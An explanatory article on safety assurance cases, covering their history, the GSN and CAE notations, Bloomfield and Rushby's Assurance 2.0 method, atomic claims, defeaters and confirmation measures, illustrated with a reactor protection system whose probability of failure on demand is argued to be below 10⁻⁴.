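# Claims in safety assurance cases: single propositions, declared assumptions and bounds on the probability of failure

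## What an assurance case is and what a claim does in it

An assurance case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system has some critical property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The argument consists of claims and the reasoning that connects them to evidence such as test reports and design reviews. Each claim is a statement about the system or its environment that is either true or false. A case always concerns a particular use. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which covers one way of drawing such arguments, defines an assurance case as an argument that a system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment". A case for a control system in one factory therefore does not apply to another factory until someone checks that the conditions match.

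### Origins and readers

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for reactor designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation introduced in 1965 made them compulsory. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes these early documents as narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Other hazardous industries followed. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that regulators set goals instead of prescribing methods, and that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167, and the inquiry that followed recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. Within a decade of the industry adopting them, reportable offshore accidents had fallen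 by more than 75%, although the industry probably made many other changes after the disaster.

In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that used computers for more of its functions, including the emergency shutdown. The engineers working on its safety case realised that they had no good way to fit computer systems into the case, so they required an explicit argument explaining how the evidence showed that the design met its safety goals. For years people wrote these arguments as ordinary prose, and reviewers struggled with them. Rushby quotes a 1995 report by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases before they could find the argument. During the 1990s engineers therefore began to lay arguments out claim by claim, as they still do today.

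The plant's operator needs the safety case to run the plant safely, which British guidance quoted in *Introduction to Safety Case Presentation* makes the primary purpose of a nuclear safety case. The regulator needs it to decide whether to allow the plant to run. Inspectors at Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), usually judge nuclear safety by assessing safety cases, under ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that assessors review the developers' argument and do not rebuild it, though they may commission independent analyses.

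The older alternative is to comply with a list of objectives. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but doesn't explicitly explain why meeting them should make the software safe. Rushby accepts that the list works, since modern airliners are very safe. He worries about new kinds of systems and new methods of checking them, where the historical record may not apply and an assessor needs to see the reasons.

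### Two notations and one method

Two notations are in wide use. Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), and researchers at the University of York originated Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Both show the argument as a diagram with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In GSN, a claim is called a "goal" and shown in a rectangle, the reasoning that links claims is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence is a "solution" in a circle. An oval with the letter A marks an assumption. Rushby finds that CAE puts more emphasis on the written justification for each step, and GSN on the structure of the whole argument. An argument drawn in either notation can still be unsound, and the GSN standard includes a warning about this.

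Robin Bloomfield, a founder of Adelard, and John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, have built a stricter method called Assurance 2.0 on top of these notations. It keeps the tree of claims and adds rules about what counts as a good step, how to weigh evidence and how to look for objections. Their two-page summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), describes claims as "atomic propositions in natural language", meaning that each claim makes one assertion and serves as a unit in the argument. Authors may mark some claims as assumptions. Other claims may state probabilities, and Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴.

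### A small case: the reactor protection system

A reactor protection system monitors a nuclear reactor and acts when conditions become dangerous. The one described in EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for a British power station design processes measurements such as thermal power, temperature and coolant pressure, and starts other safety systems when an incident requires them. A much simpler system might only have to shut the reactor down when called upon. Each call to do so is a demand, and the probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from those it receives in use.

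The engineers want to show that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, and they rely on random tests. Some real nuclear cases work this way, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, use one as their worked example. A simplified version has a top claim and five others:

- Top claim: the protection system's probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻⁴.
- Subclaim: the test oracle recorded a correct shutdown on every one of the N demands in the test campaign.
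- Subclaim: the test oracle is sound.
- Subclaim: the software in the tests is the software in the plant.
- Subclaim, declared as an assumption: the test demands follow the operational profile.
- Sideclaim: the four subclaims cover every condition that the statistical theory of testing requires.

The test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's outcome was correct. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the demands on the system in use. N is a large number that the engineers work out from the theory.

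In a diagram, the top claim sits above a single argument step, and the four subclaims sit below the step. The argument step links the subclaims to the parent claim they are said to establish. Its written justification refers here to the theory that connects a long run of successful random tests to a low probability of failure. The sideclaim, drawn beside the step, states the conditions under which the step is sound. Here the condition is that nobody has left anything out of the list.

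Three of the subclaims rest on evidence: the test report, the records of how the engineers checked the oracle, and the configuration records that identify the software. The sideclaim also needs support, perhaps from an expert review of how a test campaign can give misleading results. The assumption has no evidence beneath it because its author has declared that it should be taken as true without support. Such assumptions are a normal part of a case. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026, quoted in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), lists "explicit assumptions" among the contents of an assurance argument.

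Bloomfield and Rushby ask authors to bring evidence into the argument in two stages, with a claim about what the engineers measured followed by a claim about what the measurement means. The test report directly supports only the first claim, that the oracle recorded N correct shutdowns. Inferring reliability from that claim requires a theory with its own conditions. An author who jumps straight from the report to the top claim hides the theory and its conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby begin their own example with that jump and then break it down. Their first attempt at a measured claim, "Passed N tests", is nearly worthless because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures are ignored. The subclaim about the test campaign therefore includes the word "every".

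### Defeaters and the weight of evidence

A defeater is a recorded reason to doubt part of an assurance case, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or an argument step. Suppose a reviewer finds in the oracle's records that the engineers checked it against the previous version of the protection system, and the requirements have changed a little since then. This is an undercutting defeater because it weakens the support for the claim that the oracle is sound without showing that the claim is false. A rebutting defeater would be evidence that the claim is false, such as a test in which the oracle recorded a correct shutdown but the instruments show that none took place.

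How much is the old evidence about the oracle worth? The answer depends on subjective probability, which is a person's degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). An assessor who gives the claim "the test oracle is sound" a subjective probability of 0.95 believes that there is one chance in twenty that it is false. To weigh evidence *e* for a claim *c*, the assessor asks how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. Among the measures that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is one by Kemeny and Oppenheim:

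(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

If the assessor puts the first probability at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, the measure is 0.8, and the evidence is strong. But an oracle that mishandles only the changed requirements would have done as well against the old system as a sound one, so both probabilities are 0.9 and the measure is zero. Although the oracle passed, the result gives the assessor no evidence on the point in dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers into the formula. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high are enough to identify uninformative evidence like this.

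To defeat the defeater, the engineers can check the oracle against the new requirements and add the results to the case. If they can show that the risk is negligible, they can instead accept the defeater as a residual doubt. Either way, the objection stays on file with its answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record format with a field for the reason for including or dismissing each objection. It lists unsupported inference steps and mismatches between evidence and claim as typical entries. The reason matters most when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer will want to check that decision.

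### Deductive and inductive steps

An argument step is deductive if the parent claim must be true whenever the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. It is inductive if they strongly support the parent claim but could all be true while the parent is false. For example, the step in the protection system's case becomes inductive if we remove the subclaim that the software in the tests is the software in the plant, and the sideclaim that the list is complete. The remaining argument is still persuasive, but everything in it could be true of a plant that runs a different, faulty version of the software.

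The engineers who developed the first structured safety cases expected their arguments to be inductive. A proof of safety seemed out of reach because nobody can test every path through a program of even moderate size or know everything about a system and its environment. Rushby objects that there is no generally accepted way to judge how good an inductive argument is, and that authors who are unsure whether a step is strong enough tend to add extra material just in case. A reviewer can check a deductive step by looking for a situation where all the subclaims are true but the claim they support is false. If such a situation exists, a subclaim is missing or the reasoning is wrong. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

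A deductive argument in this sense does not prove that the reactor is safe. Its premises are plausible rather than certain, and so is its conclusion. The uncertainty lies in the evidence, the assumptions and the sideclaims, not in the reasoning. An author can make any weak step deductive by adding a sideclaim that the subclaims are enough, because a sideclaim works logically like one more subclaim, and the parent follows from all of them together. Bloomfield and Rushby even suggest doing this on purpose in early drafts, with an unsupported "something missing here" sideclaim as a reminder of unfinished work. Requiring deductive steps therefore does not remove doubt by itself. It shows where the doubt is, which helps only if somebody then asks for support there. Bloomfield and Rushby note in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) that the conditions in sideclaims are often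 the main source of residual doubt, which is why they keep sideclaims separate from the other subclaims.

The protection system also shows where the rule is hard to meet. Even with a perfect oracle, the right software and a correct operational profile, a system with a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴ might pass all N tests by luck, so the subclaims do not strictly entail the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's own version of the top claim includes a level of confidence alongside the bound, and the theory of testing can justify a claim in that form. Rushby called the demand for deductive steps "a radical proposal" in 2015 and left open whether it would be feasible in practice. The 2024 summary still allows for steps that are not deductive, which the case's author flags as inductive and treats with special care.

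Reviewers could raise objections indefinitely, so the method needs a stopping point. Bloomfield and Rushby take theirs from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. A case is indefeasible when its authors and assessors have considered every credible doubt and are confident that no new information would change the decision. Some doubts may remain if people know about them and have judged their risk to be negligible. For the protection system, this means that any late objection should either be on file already with an answer or make no difference to whether the reactor should run. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this standard as demanding. It also relies on human judgement, because nobody can list objections that no one has thought of.

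## One claim, one proposition

Each claim should be atomic, meaning that it states a single proposition. Suppose that one box in the protection system's diagram reads "the test oracle is sound and the software in the tests is the software in the plant". The configuration records support only the second half. A reviewer who doubts the oracle has to challenge the whole box, including the half that nobody disputes.

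A claim is "atomic" in the grammatical sense if it makes only one assertion, and in the logical sense if the argument uses it as a unit, regardless of any structure inside it. The claim about the oracle and the software is not atomic in the grammatical sense, but an argument can still use it as a unit.

### The grammatical rule

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) requires every goal in GSN to contain "a single goal statement, expressed as a proposition". The statement must be a noun phrase that identifies the subject, followed by a verb phrase that asserts something about it, as in "System X can tolerate single component failures". A reference to evidence, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1", is just a noun phrase because it doesn't claim anything. Guidance in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls for the same form. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović,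 Gallina and colleagues, 2025) turns the GSN standard into a form that computers can process, where each element of a diagram has a yes-or-no property called "true", so a claim that is half right can't be given a sensible value.

The binding rule is weaker than it looks. "The pumps work and the valves work" is one sentence, and it is either true or false, so it is arguably a single proposition. The instruction to make only one assertion comes from the standard's guidance, which is advisory. It tells authors to state claims atomically, and assumptions too, and it gives two warning signs:

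- more than one verb phrase, as in "the pump starts within a second and runs for a day"
- more than one noun phrase before a single verb phrase, as in "the pumps and the valves are reliable"

These signs are only hints. The SCSC's own example of a claim that needs splitting into two goals is "the design accommodates common-cause and common-mode faults". (Common-cause faults disable several components through a shared cause, and common-mode faults make several components fail in the same way.) This sentence shows neither sign, because it has one subject and one verb but two objects. The signs can also appear in a claim that doesn't need splitting. "Pump A and pump B together deliver enough water to cool the core" has two subjects but makes one assertion, which may be true even if neither pump is powerful enough alone.

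Some authors break the rule by writing a long summary of the argument in a single box, which the SCSC calls the "essay in the box". For example, a goal might read "independent engineers tested the system on a validated rig, found no failures and judged it fit for use". This goal contains claims about the engineers, the rig, the results and the verdict, and the diagram has nowhere to support each of them. The SCSC recommends giving each claim its own goal and using the structure of the diagram to show the argument.

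The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) gives the same advice on atomic claims as Version 3 (2021), and its rule differs only in using "each GSN goal" instead of "each goal". The group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) covers new symbols and makes identifiers mandatory, but lists no change to the wording of goals.

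The working group doesn't always follow its own advice. Its list of changes includes an example goal that the ways in which some software may contribute to a hazard are "completely and correctly identified". A list can be complete but contain mistakes, or be correct but leave something out, so an author who took the guidance literally would write two goals.

### The logical sense

Bloomfield and Rushby read an assurance argument as an informal proof in which each claim is a unit. Call the four subclaims in the protection system's case A, B, C and D, the sideclaim S and the top claim T. The argument step then has this form:

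(S and A and B and C and D) implies T

This is propositional logic, which treats each statement as a unit and joins statements with words such as "and", "or" and "if". Software can therefore easily check the form of a case without interpreting its claims. The diagram must be connected, have no loops and have a single top claim, and every branch must end in evidence or an assumption.

Such a check does not test meaning, however. If someone replaced the top claim with "the reactor is blue", the form would still be valid. People have to read the written justification and decide whether the subclaims establish the parent. The software can't detect a compound claim either, since a single letter can stand for "the oracle is sound and the software is the same" just as it can for any other claim. Any claim an author puts in a box is atomic in the logical sense, so the logic does not enforce the grammatical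 rule.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such simple logic can handle a real system because they move the complicated reasoning out of the argument. A proof that a program meets its specification may take thousands of steps, but a verification tool carries them out. The argument needs only the claim "source code x satisfies specification y", with the tool's result as evidence.

Even when the logic is simple, a case has a gap if a step needs claim C and the argument below it establishes only a weaker claim C′. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a diagram prevents most mismatches in wording, because both steps share one box. It can't prevent an inadequate justification that establishes only C′. This mistake is easy to make with a compound claim, where the argument below a box marked "A and B" may establish only A.

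Bloomfield and Rushby have also taken part in experiments that do analyse the meaning of claims. Language models translated each claim into an object, a property and an environment for a reasoning tool to analyse.

In their December 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby relax the definition of a claim, which can now be an atomic proposition "or a conjunction or disjunction of these", meaning several propositions joined by "and" or by "or". This fits their earlier description of argument steps, which can split a claim joined by "and" into its parts. The danger is in applying evidence to a compound claim without splitting it first.

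### How evidence can support half a claim

Evidence can support a claim without supporting something that follows from it. Suppose someone draws a card from a well-shuffled pack and tells you that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1/52 to 1/4. If the card is the ace of hearts, it must be red, but the probability that it is red stays at 1/2.

A confirmation measure puts a number on this kind of support. It compares the probability of a claim before and after the evidence comes in, and the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure used earlier for the test oracle is one of the family. John Maynard Keynes proposed another in 1921. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, it is

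Keynes(*C*, *E*) = log [ P(*C* | *E*) / P(*C*) ]

P(*C*) is the probability of the claim before the evidence and P(*C* | *E*) is its probability given the evidence. The measure is positive if the evidence makes the claim more probable, negative if it makes it less probable, and zero if it makes no difference. Any base will do for the logarithm, and base 10 gives these results for the card:

| Claim | Before | After | Ratio | Keynes's measure |
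|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card is an ace | 1/13 | 1 | 13 | 1.11 |
| The card is a heart | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| The card is the ace of hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 | 13 | 1.11 |
| The card is red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

"The card is the ace of hearts" combines the first two claims and gets the same score, 1.11, as "the card is an ace". All of its support is for the card being an ace. An assessor who sees only the compound claim and its score cannot tell that the evidence is irrelevant to the suit. Even with this evidence, the compound claim is probably false, with a probability of 1/4, so a high score does not mean high confidence.

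Other measures lead to the same conclusions about the card. I. J. Good's measure, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. The ratio is 17 for the ace of hearts and 1 for "red", again meaning no support. Bloomfield and Rushby see some value in using several measures, because assessors must answer different questions for each. Keynes's measure can also be calculated from P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E*), and by Bayes' theorem the two answers must match. If an assessor's estimates give different answers, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

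Keynes's measure makes compound claims look better than they are. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert who is neutral about a claim (a probability of 0.5) and becomes confident of it (0.9) after seeing the evidence. The measure is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm". For two such claims that are independent of each other, both before and after the evidence, the probability that both are true rises from 0.25 to 0.81, and the measure for the compound is 0.51. Joining the claims doubles the score, although the compound is less likely to be true than either part. If a project accepted evidence only above a threshold of 0.4, each claim would fail on its own, but an author could get both accepted by joining them with "and".

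Tomoji Shogenji's measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss, avoids this. It is 1 − log P(*C* | *E*) / log P(*C*), and it gives 0.85 for each of the two claims and for the compound. For the card, it gives the ace of hearts 0.65, between 1 for "ace" and 0 for "heart". That is an improvement, but an assessor still can't tell from 0.65 that one half has no support, and has to look at the halves separately.

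People make a similar mistake without any formulas. In a well-known psychology experiment, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then choose the more probable of two claims:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

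Most people choose the second. It can't be the more probable claim, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a more recent interpretation, that people answer a question about confirmation even when the experimenter asks about probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 2% with or without the description, and that the description raises the probability that she is an active feminist from 10% to 80%. If her job and her politics are independent, the description raises the probability of the second claim from 0.2% to 1.6%. Keynes's measure is then 0.9 for the second claim and zero for the first, although the first is still more probable, at 2%.

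Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this refutes the charge of fallacy. It may well explain the participants' answer, but they still got the question they were asked wrong. An assessor who made the same substitution would accept a claim because the evidence fits part of it well. For assurance, Bloomfield and Rushby require every part of a claim joined by "and" to have its own indefeasible support. The description of Linda therefore cannot establish the second claim, because it gives no reason to believe that she works in a bank.

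### Hard cases

Splitting a claim means replacing it with parts that are together equivalent to it. Logic alone doesn't determine when to stop splitting, because any claim P can be split into "P or Q" and "P or not Q", though no engineer would want that pair in a safety case. A more practical test is whether the parts would need different evidence or attract different objections.

The claim **"All hazards are mitigated"** has one subject and one verb, but it makes a separate assertion about every hazard. One hazard might be under control while another is not, and each will usually need its own evidence. The SCSC warns that such a claim is oversimplified if the engineers have dealt only with the major hazards. The next section, on wording, covers what "mitigated" means. The claim is reasonable near the top of a case as long as the next step goes through the hazards one by one. That step needs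 support for the completeness of the list, because the claim includes hazards that nobody has thought of.

The corresponding goal in Version 2 of the GSN standard shows how to do this, and also where splitting would be a mistake. The goal is that all identified hazards "have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated", and a separate assumption is that all hazards have been identified. Splitting the goal at "or" would create two subclaims, that all the hazards have been eliminated and that they have all been sufficiently mitigated. An argument step requires all its subclaims to be true, so the case would have to show both. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group instead splits the goal by hazard, so that each hazard can be either eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. Its subclaims are that the first hazard has been eliminated, the second has a probability below 10⁻⁶ per year and the third has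 a probability below 10⁻³ per year.

The conditional claim "If the coolant pressure falls below its limit, the system starts a shutdown" makes a single assertion, about the connection between the pressure and the shutdown, even though it contains two verb phrases, which is one of the warning signs of a compound claim. Splitting it would produce the claim that the pressure falls below its limit, which the author never made.

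GSN also allows an author to move a condition into an assumption attached to the goal. This suits a condition that should always hold, such as a power supply staying within its rated voltage. It doesn't suit an occasional event like a fall in pressure, because the author would be assuming that the event is happening. A conditional claim also needs evidence from situations where its condition holds. A thousand tests in which the pressure never fell would hardly support the claim about the coolant, even though they wouldn't contradict it.

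"The new protection system is at least as reliable as the old one" is a single proposition because it states one relation between the two systems. Engineers might support it by showing that, for the same operational profile, the new system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and the old system's is above 10⁻⁴. Together these subclaims imply the comparison, but they are not parts of it, because it could still be true if one of them were false, for example if both systems had pfds far above 10⁻⁴. By contrast, "at least as reliable and as fast as the old one" contains two comparisons, and each needs its own measurements.

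A claim can include a number and a time limit and still be a single proposition. The SCSC uses the goal "System has a failure rate of <1x10-6 per annum" in its examples. The number and the period belong together because a rate of one in a million is meaningless without a period. A time limit that defines failure also belongs in the claim. If the protection system must act within two seconds, then "the probability of failing to shut the reactor down within two seconds of a demand is below 10⁻⁴" is one claim. However, "the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and will stay there for ten years" is two claims, because tests on today's system can support the first part, while the second also depends on maintenance, ageing parts and future changes to the plant.

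### What splitting costs

Each split adds boxes to the diagram, and each new box needs support and review. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that arguments can easily become "overwhelmingly large", and so hard to evaluate. For example, the subclaim that the oracle recorded a correct shutdown on every one of the N demands makes, strictly speaking, N assertions, but giving each its own box would add thousands of boxes and help nobody. All the results come from the same campaign and oracle, and if one test fails, reviewers can identify it from the log.

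Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping long lists like this in the evidence and out of the argument. They note that the lists aren't always obvious. One objective in the aviation guidelines DO-178C, "software load control is established", sounds like a single judgement, but its definition covers the executable code and any data files loaded into the equipment, so someone has to check each file. The argument can still contain a single claim if the evidence for it includes the record for each file.

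Splitting a claim can also hide interactions between hazards. A plant might respond to a fire by cutting the electricity and to a coolant leak by starting electric pumps. The claims "the fire hazard is mitigated" and "the leak hazard is mitigated" may both be true when only one hazard occurs at a time. But if a fire causes a leak, cutting the electricity disables the pumps. Solid evidence for each claim separately would not reveal this conflict.

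For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby require a sideclaim that the engineers have considered all the hazards "both individually and in combination", not just that the list of hazards is complete. Twenty hazards form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more. No diagram could show them all, so engineers have to support the sideclaim with a recognised method of hazard analysis and evidence that they applied it diligently. If they already know that a particular combination is dangerous, they can give it a claim of its own, such as "the pumps keep running when a fire and a leak occur together". That claim involves two hazards but is a single assertion, and splitting it would leave out the case where both occur at once.

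A diagram of separate subclaims can also fail to show why there are several. They might cover different circumstances, such as normal operation and maintenance, or give different reasons for believing the same thing, such as testing and analysis of the code. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, logically, every subclaim must be true in both cases, but the two arrangements affect confidence differently. Readers might also mistake each link for a separate argument that could stand alone, so SCSC stresses in Version 3 that the links from several subclaims to their parent form an "indivisible combination".

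A compound claim can stay whole when it uses "or" to join genuine alternatives or when it summarises many similar results that share the same evidence. It can also appear high in the case if the next step splits it into its parts. It is much harder to defend directly above a single piece of evidence, because the evidence may support only half of it. A compound assumption is worse still, because nothing beneath it would show a reviewer that the author had thought about only one of the parts.

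## Wording a claim in natural language

Engineers write claims in ordinary language because many of the people who need an assurance case can't read formal logic. Graydon (2015), in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, includes certifiers, operators who change working procedures and developers who later modify the system among these people. Software engineers learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not. Even researchers who want computers to check assurance cases, such as Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), acknowledge that the cases are mainly for people to read.

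A sentence in natural language can mean one thing to its author and another to its reader. Reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, warn that authors sometimes forget this. Graydon cites a review by Greenwell and colleagues, who found 45 fallacies in three real safety arguments. Ten were misuses of language, all of them ambiguities.

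### Ambiguous, vague and shifting words

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a word or phrase has several meanings. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example "A warning light shall flash momentarily". A British reader expects one brief flash, while an American reader may expect the light to start flashing in a moment.

In structural ambiguity, the grammar allows several readings even if every word is clear. The working group's example is the claim "System functional software requirements development is acceptably safe". Its subject could be any of these:

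- the functional requirements for the software
- the functional requirements for the system
- the system requirements that engineers have allocated to software
- the interface between the system and the software
- the development of the requirements

Each reading needs different evidence. To support the last one, for example, an engineer would have to examine how a team works, not what it produced. The phrase is ambiguous because it stacks words without prepositions to show how they relate. A longer phrase, such as "the functional requirements for the software", fixes this. The position of "only" can also make a claim ambiguous. "The operator can only reset the system after a shutdown" might mean that a reset is impossible at other times, or that the operator can do nothing else after a shutdown.

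Vague words have one meaning but no clear boundary. The working group lists 14 that are essentially meaningless in a claim unless defined, including "appropriate", "effective", "normal" and "timely". It tells authors to define such words in terms that somebody can verify, so "a timely shutdown" might become "a shutdown within two seconds".

"Mitigated" needs a definition just as much, though it isn't on that list. "All hazards are mitigated" could mean that every hazard has a safeguard, that the safeguards have reduced the risks, or that every risk is now below a stated limit. A regulator can tell whether the risks are low enough only if the claim has the last meaning. The working group similarly warns against beginning a case with "Interlocks fitted to machinery" when the real objective is to reduce the risk from a hazard. An interlock is meant to prevent a machine from running in a dangerous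 state, such as with its guard open, but it might be fitted and not work.

Authors can also claim too much or too little. A single exception makes a claim with "all" or "every" false, so the working group asks authors to consider whether they can justify such a strong word. A claim such as "Some hazards have been identified" is easy to support but does not help readers decide whether a system is safe.

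Some words change meaning partway through an argument. Readers assume that a term keeps the scope it had higher up in the diagram, but "software" might refer to an entire embedded system at one level and a single application at the next. The step between the levels then looks sound because the word is the same. In the protection system's case, one subclaim is that the software in the tests is the software in the plant. If "software" means only the program, and not the stored pressure limit that triggers a shutdown, the subclaim would be true even if the plant ran the right program with the wrong limit. The working group's remedy is to add a qualifier, such as "application software" or "control software".

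### Making "acceptably safe" precise

A vague top claim such as "The system is acceptably safe" can be appropriate, because it states what the regulator wants to know and the argument can make it precise further down. The Assurance 2.0 term for this is concretion. In *CLARISSA*, Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues (2023) define it as supporting one claim with another that is more precise, more measurable and less abstract. Their example goes from "is correct" to "satisfies DO-178C", the aviation software guidelines.

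The top claim for the protection system might develop like this:

1. The system is acceptably safe.
2. The reactor protection system is acceptably safe for use at this plant.
3. The reactor protection system shuts this plant's reactor down reliably enough when called upon.
4. The reactor protection system's probability of failure on demand at this plant is below 10⁻⁴.

The second version identifies the system and where it will operate. The third says which failure matters, and the fourth replaces "reliably enough" with a number. (Even this figure leaves some things unstated, which a later section covers.)

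Part of the meaning can get lost at each step. The third version leaves out any harm from shutting the reactor down unnecessarily. The fourth assumes that 10⁻⁴ is low enough, which depends partly on how often demands occur. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻⁴ would fail on average about once in 10,000 years with one demand a year, but about once in 100 years with a hundred demands a year. A critic could therefore accept all the test results and still reject the case on the grounds that 10⁻⁴ is the wrong target. For this reason, the argument needs a justification for each concretion, and a sideclaim for any condition the justification relies on.

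Authors can also work upwards from the evidence. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group starts one example with a fault tree analysis, which calculates how component failures could combine to cause a hazard. The analysis supports the claim that the hazardous failure rate "is 1e-5 per hour". This in turn supports a claim that the system meets its failure rate requirement, and eventually the claim that it is acceptably safe. Read literally, the first claim would be false if the rate were slightly lower, so "at most 10⁻⁵ per hour" would be better.

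### What the evidence is and what it means

Concretion brings a claim closer to something engineers can measure, but a gap usually remains between the measurement and the claim. Assurance 2.0 bridges this gap with the two claims introduced earlier, a measured claim that states what the evidence is and a useful claim that states what it means.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with test coverage, which is the extent to which tests exercise a program's code. The measured claim is that engineers ran tests based on the requirements and achieved modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a demanding measure used in aviation. Roughly, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "shut down if the pressure is low or the temperature is high", one test must show that low pressure alone causes a shutdown, another must show the same for high temperature,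 and a third must cover the case where neither condition holds. The useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that can never run.

Varadarajan and colleagues also use MC/DC to support a stronger useful claim, that the code contains no unintended functions. That support depends on what engineers base the tests on. If they write the tests from the requirements and some code never runs, that code may serve a purpose nobody asked for. If they write the tests from the code, they can exercise the unwanted code too and still reach full coverage. The measured claim should therefore include the fact that the tests came from the requirements, and Varadarajan and colleagues make complete testing of the requirements a precondition. Even then, full coverage doesn't show that the program gives the right answer for every input.

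An example from the Second World War shows how separating the two claims can expose a mistake. The US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where to add armour to its planes. Examinations of planes returning from combat had produced these figures:

| Part of the plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of the plane | 1.8 |

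Of the three named parts, the fuselage had the most holes for its size, so it seemed the best place for armour. Bloomfield and Rushby split this reasoning into a measured claim, "the fuselage is the part of the plane with heaviest damage", and a useful claim that armour there would do the most for survival. The argument needs a link between damage and survival, and looking for one reveals that all the data came from planes that survived. The measured claim should therefore be that the fuselage is the part where a plane can take the heaviest damage and still return.

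The corrected claim supports the opposite conclusion. If enemy fire hit the engines about as densely as the fuselage, the missing engine holes must be in planes that never came back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore advised putting the armour where the returning planes had no bullet holes.

Test reports can have the same problem. Suppose the protection system's test rig discards any run it can't complete. The report might truthfully state that every recorded test ended in a correct shutdown, even if the rig discarded some runs because the protection system crashed. "Every recorded test" and "every test" are different measured claims, and only the second supports the useful claim about reliability.

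### Translating claims into logic

Some researchers want computers to help find such problems. Checking the form of a case can't reveal that two claims contradict each other. Translating every claim into full formal logic could, but the work would be laborious and the result hard to read.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, propose a compromise. The author keeps the English sentence and adds three kinds of labels: the object that the claim is about, the property it is said to have, and the environment where this holds. Their main example is ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones, in a case about autonomous surveillance missions. One step in the argument has these labels, slightly simplified:

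| Role in the argument | Object | Property | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent claim | ArduCopter software | fit for purpose | intended environment |
| Subclaim | ArduCopter software | possesses the overarching properties | intended environment |
| Sideclaim | overarching properties | explored as a means of compliance | intended environment |

The overarching properties are that the intended behaviour is right, that the software implements it correctly and that the software has no unacceptable effects. A program turns the step into a logical rule that the parent claim holds if the subclaim and the sideclaim both hold. Evidence becomes a set of facts. The reasoning tool s(CASP) then works backwards from the top claim to check whether it follows from the rules and facts. If it doesn't, the user can run the opposite query to find out why.

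To find inconsistencies, engineers write rules about which properties can't go together. A rule might forbid an object from being both "safe" and "hazardous", or a system with "no vulnerabilities" from having "residual security risks". The tool searches the whole case for objects that break a rule, even if the conflicting claims are on distant branches.

Other rules detect gaps. For ArduCopter, Murugesan and colleagues required every assessment in the case to have the property "process complete". The security assessment failed this check. The tool counts a property as missing whenever it can't derive it from the case, so a reviewer can ask whether the assessment is unfinished or someone forgot to record that it was complete.

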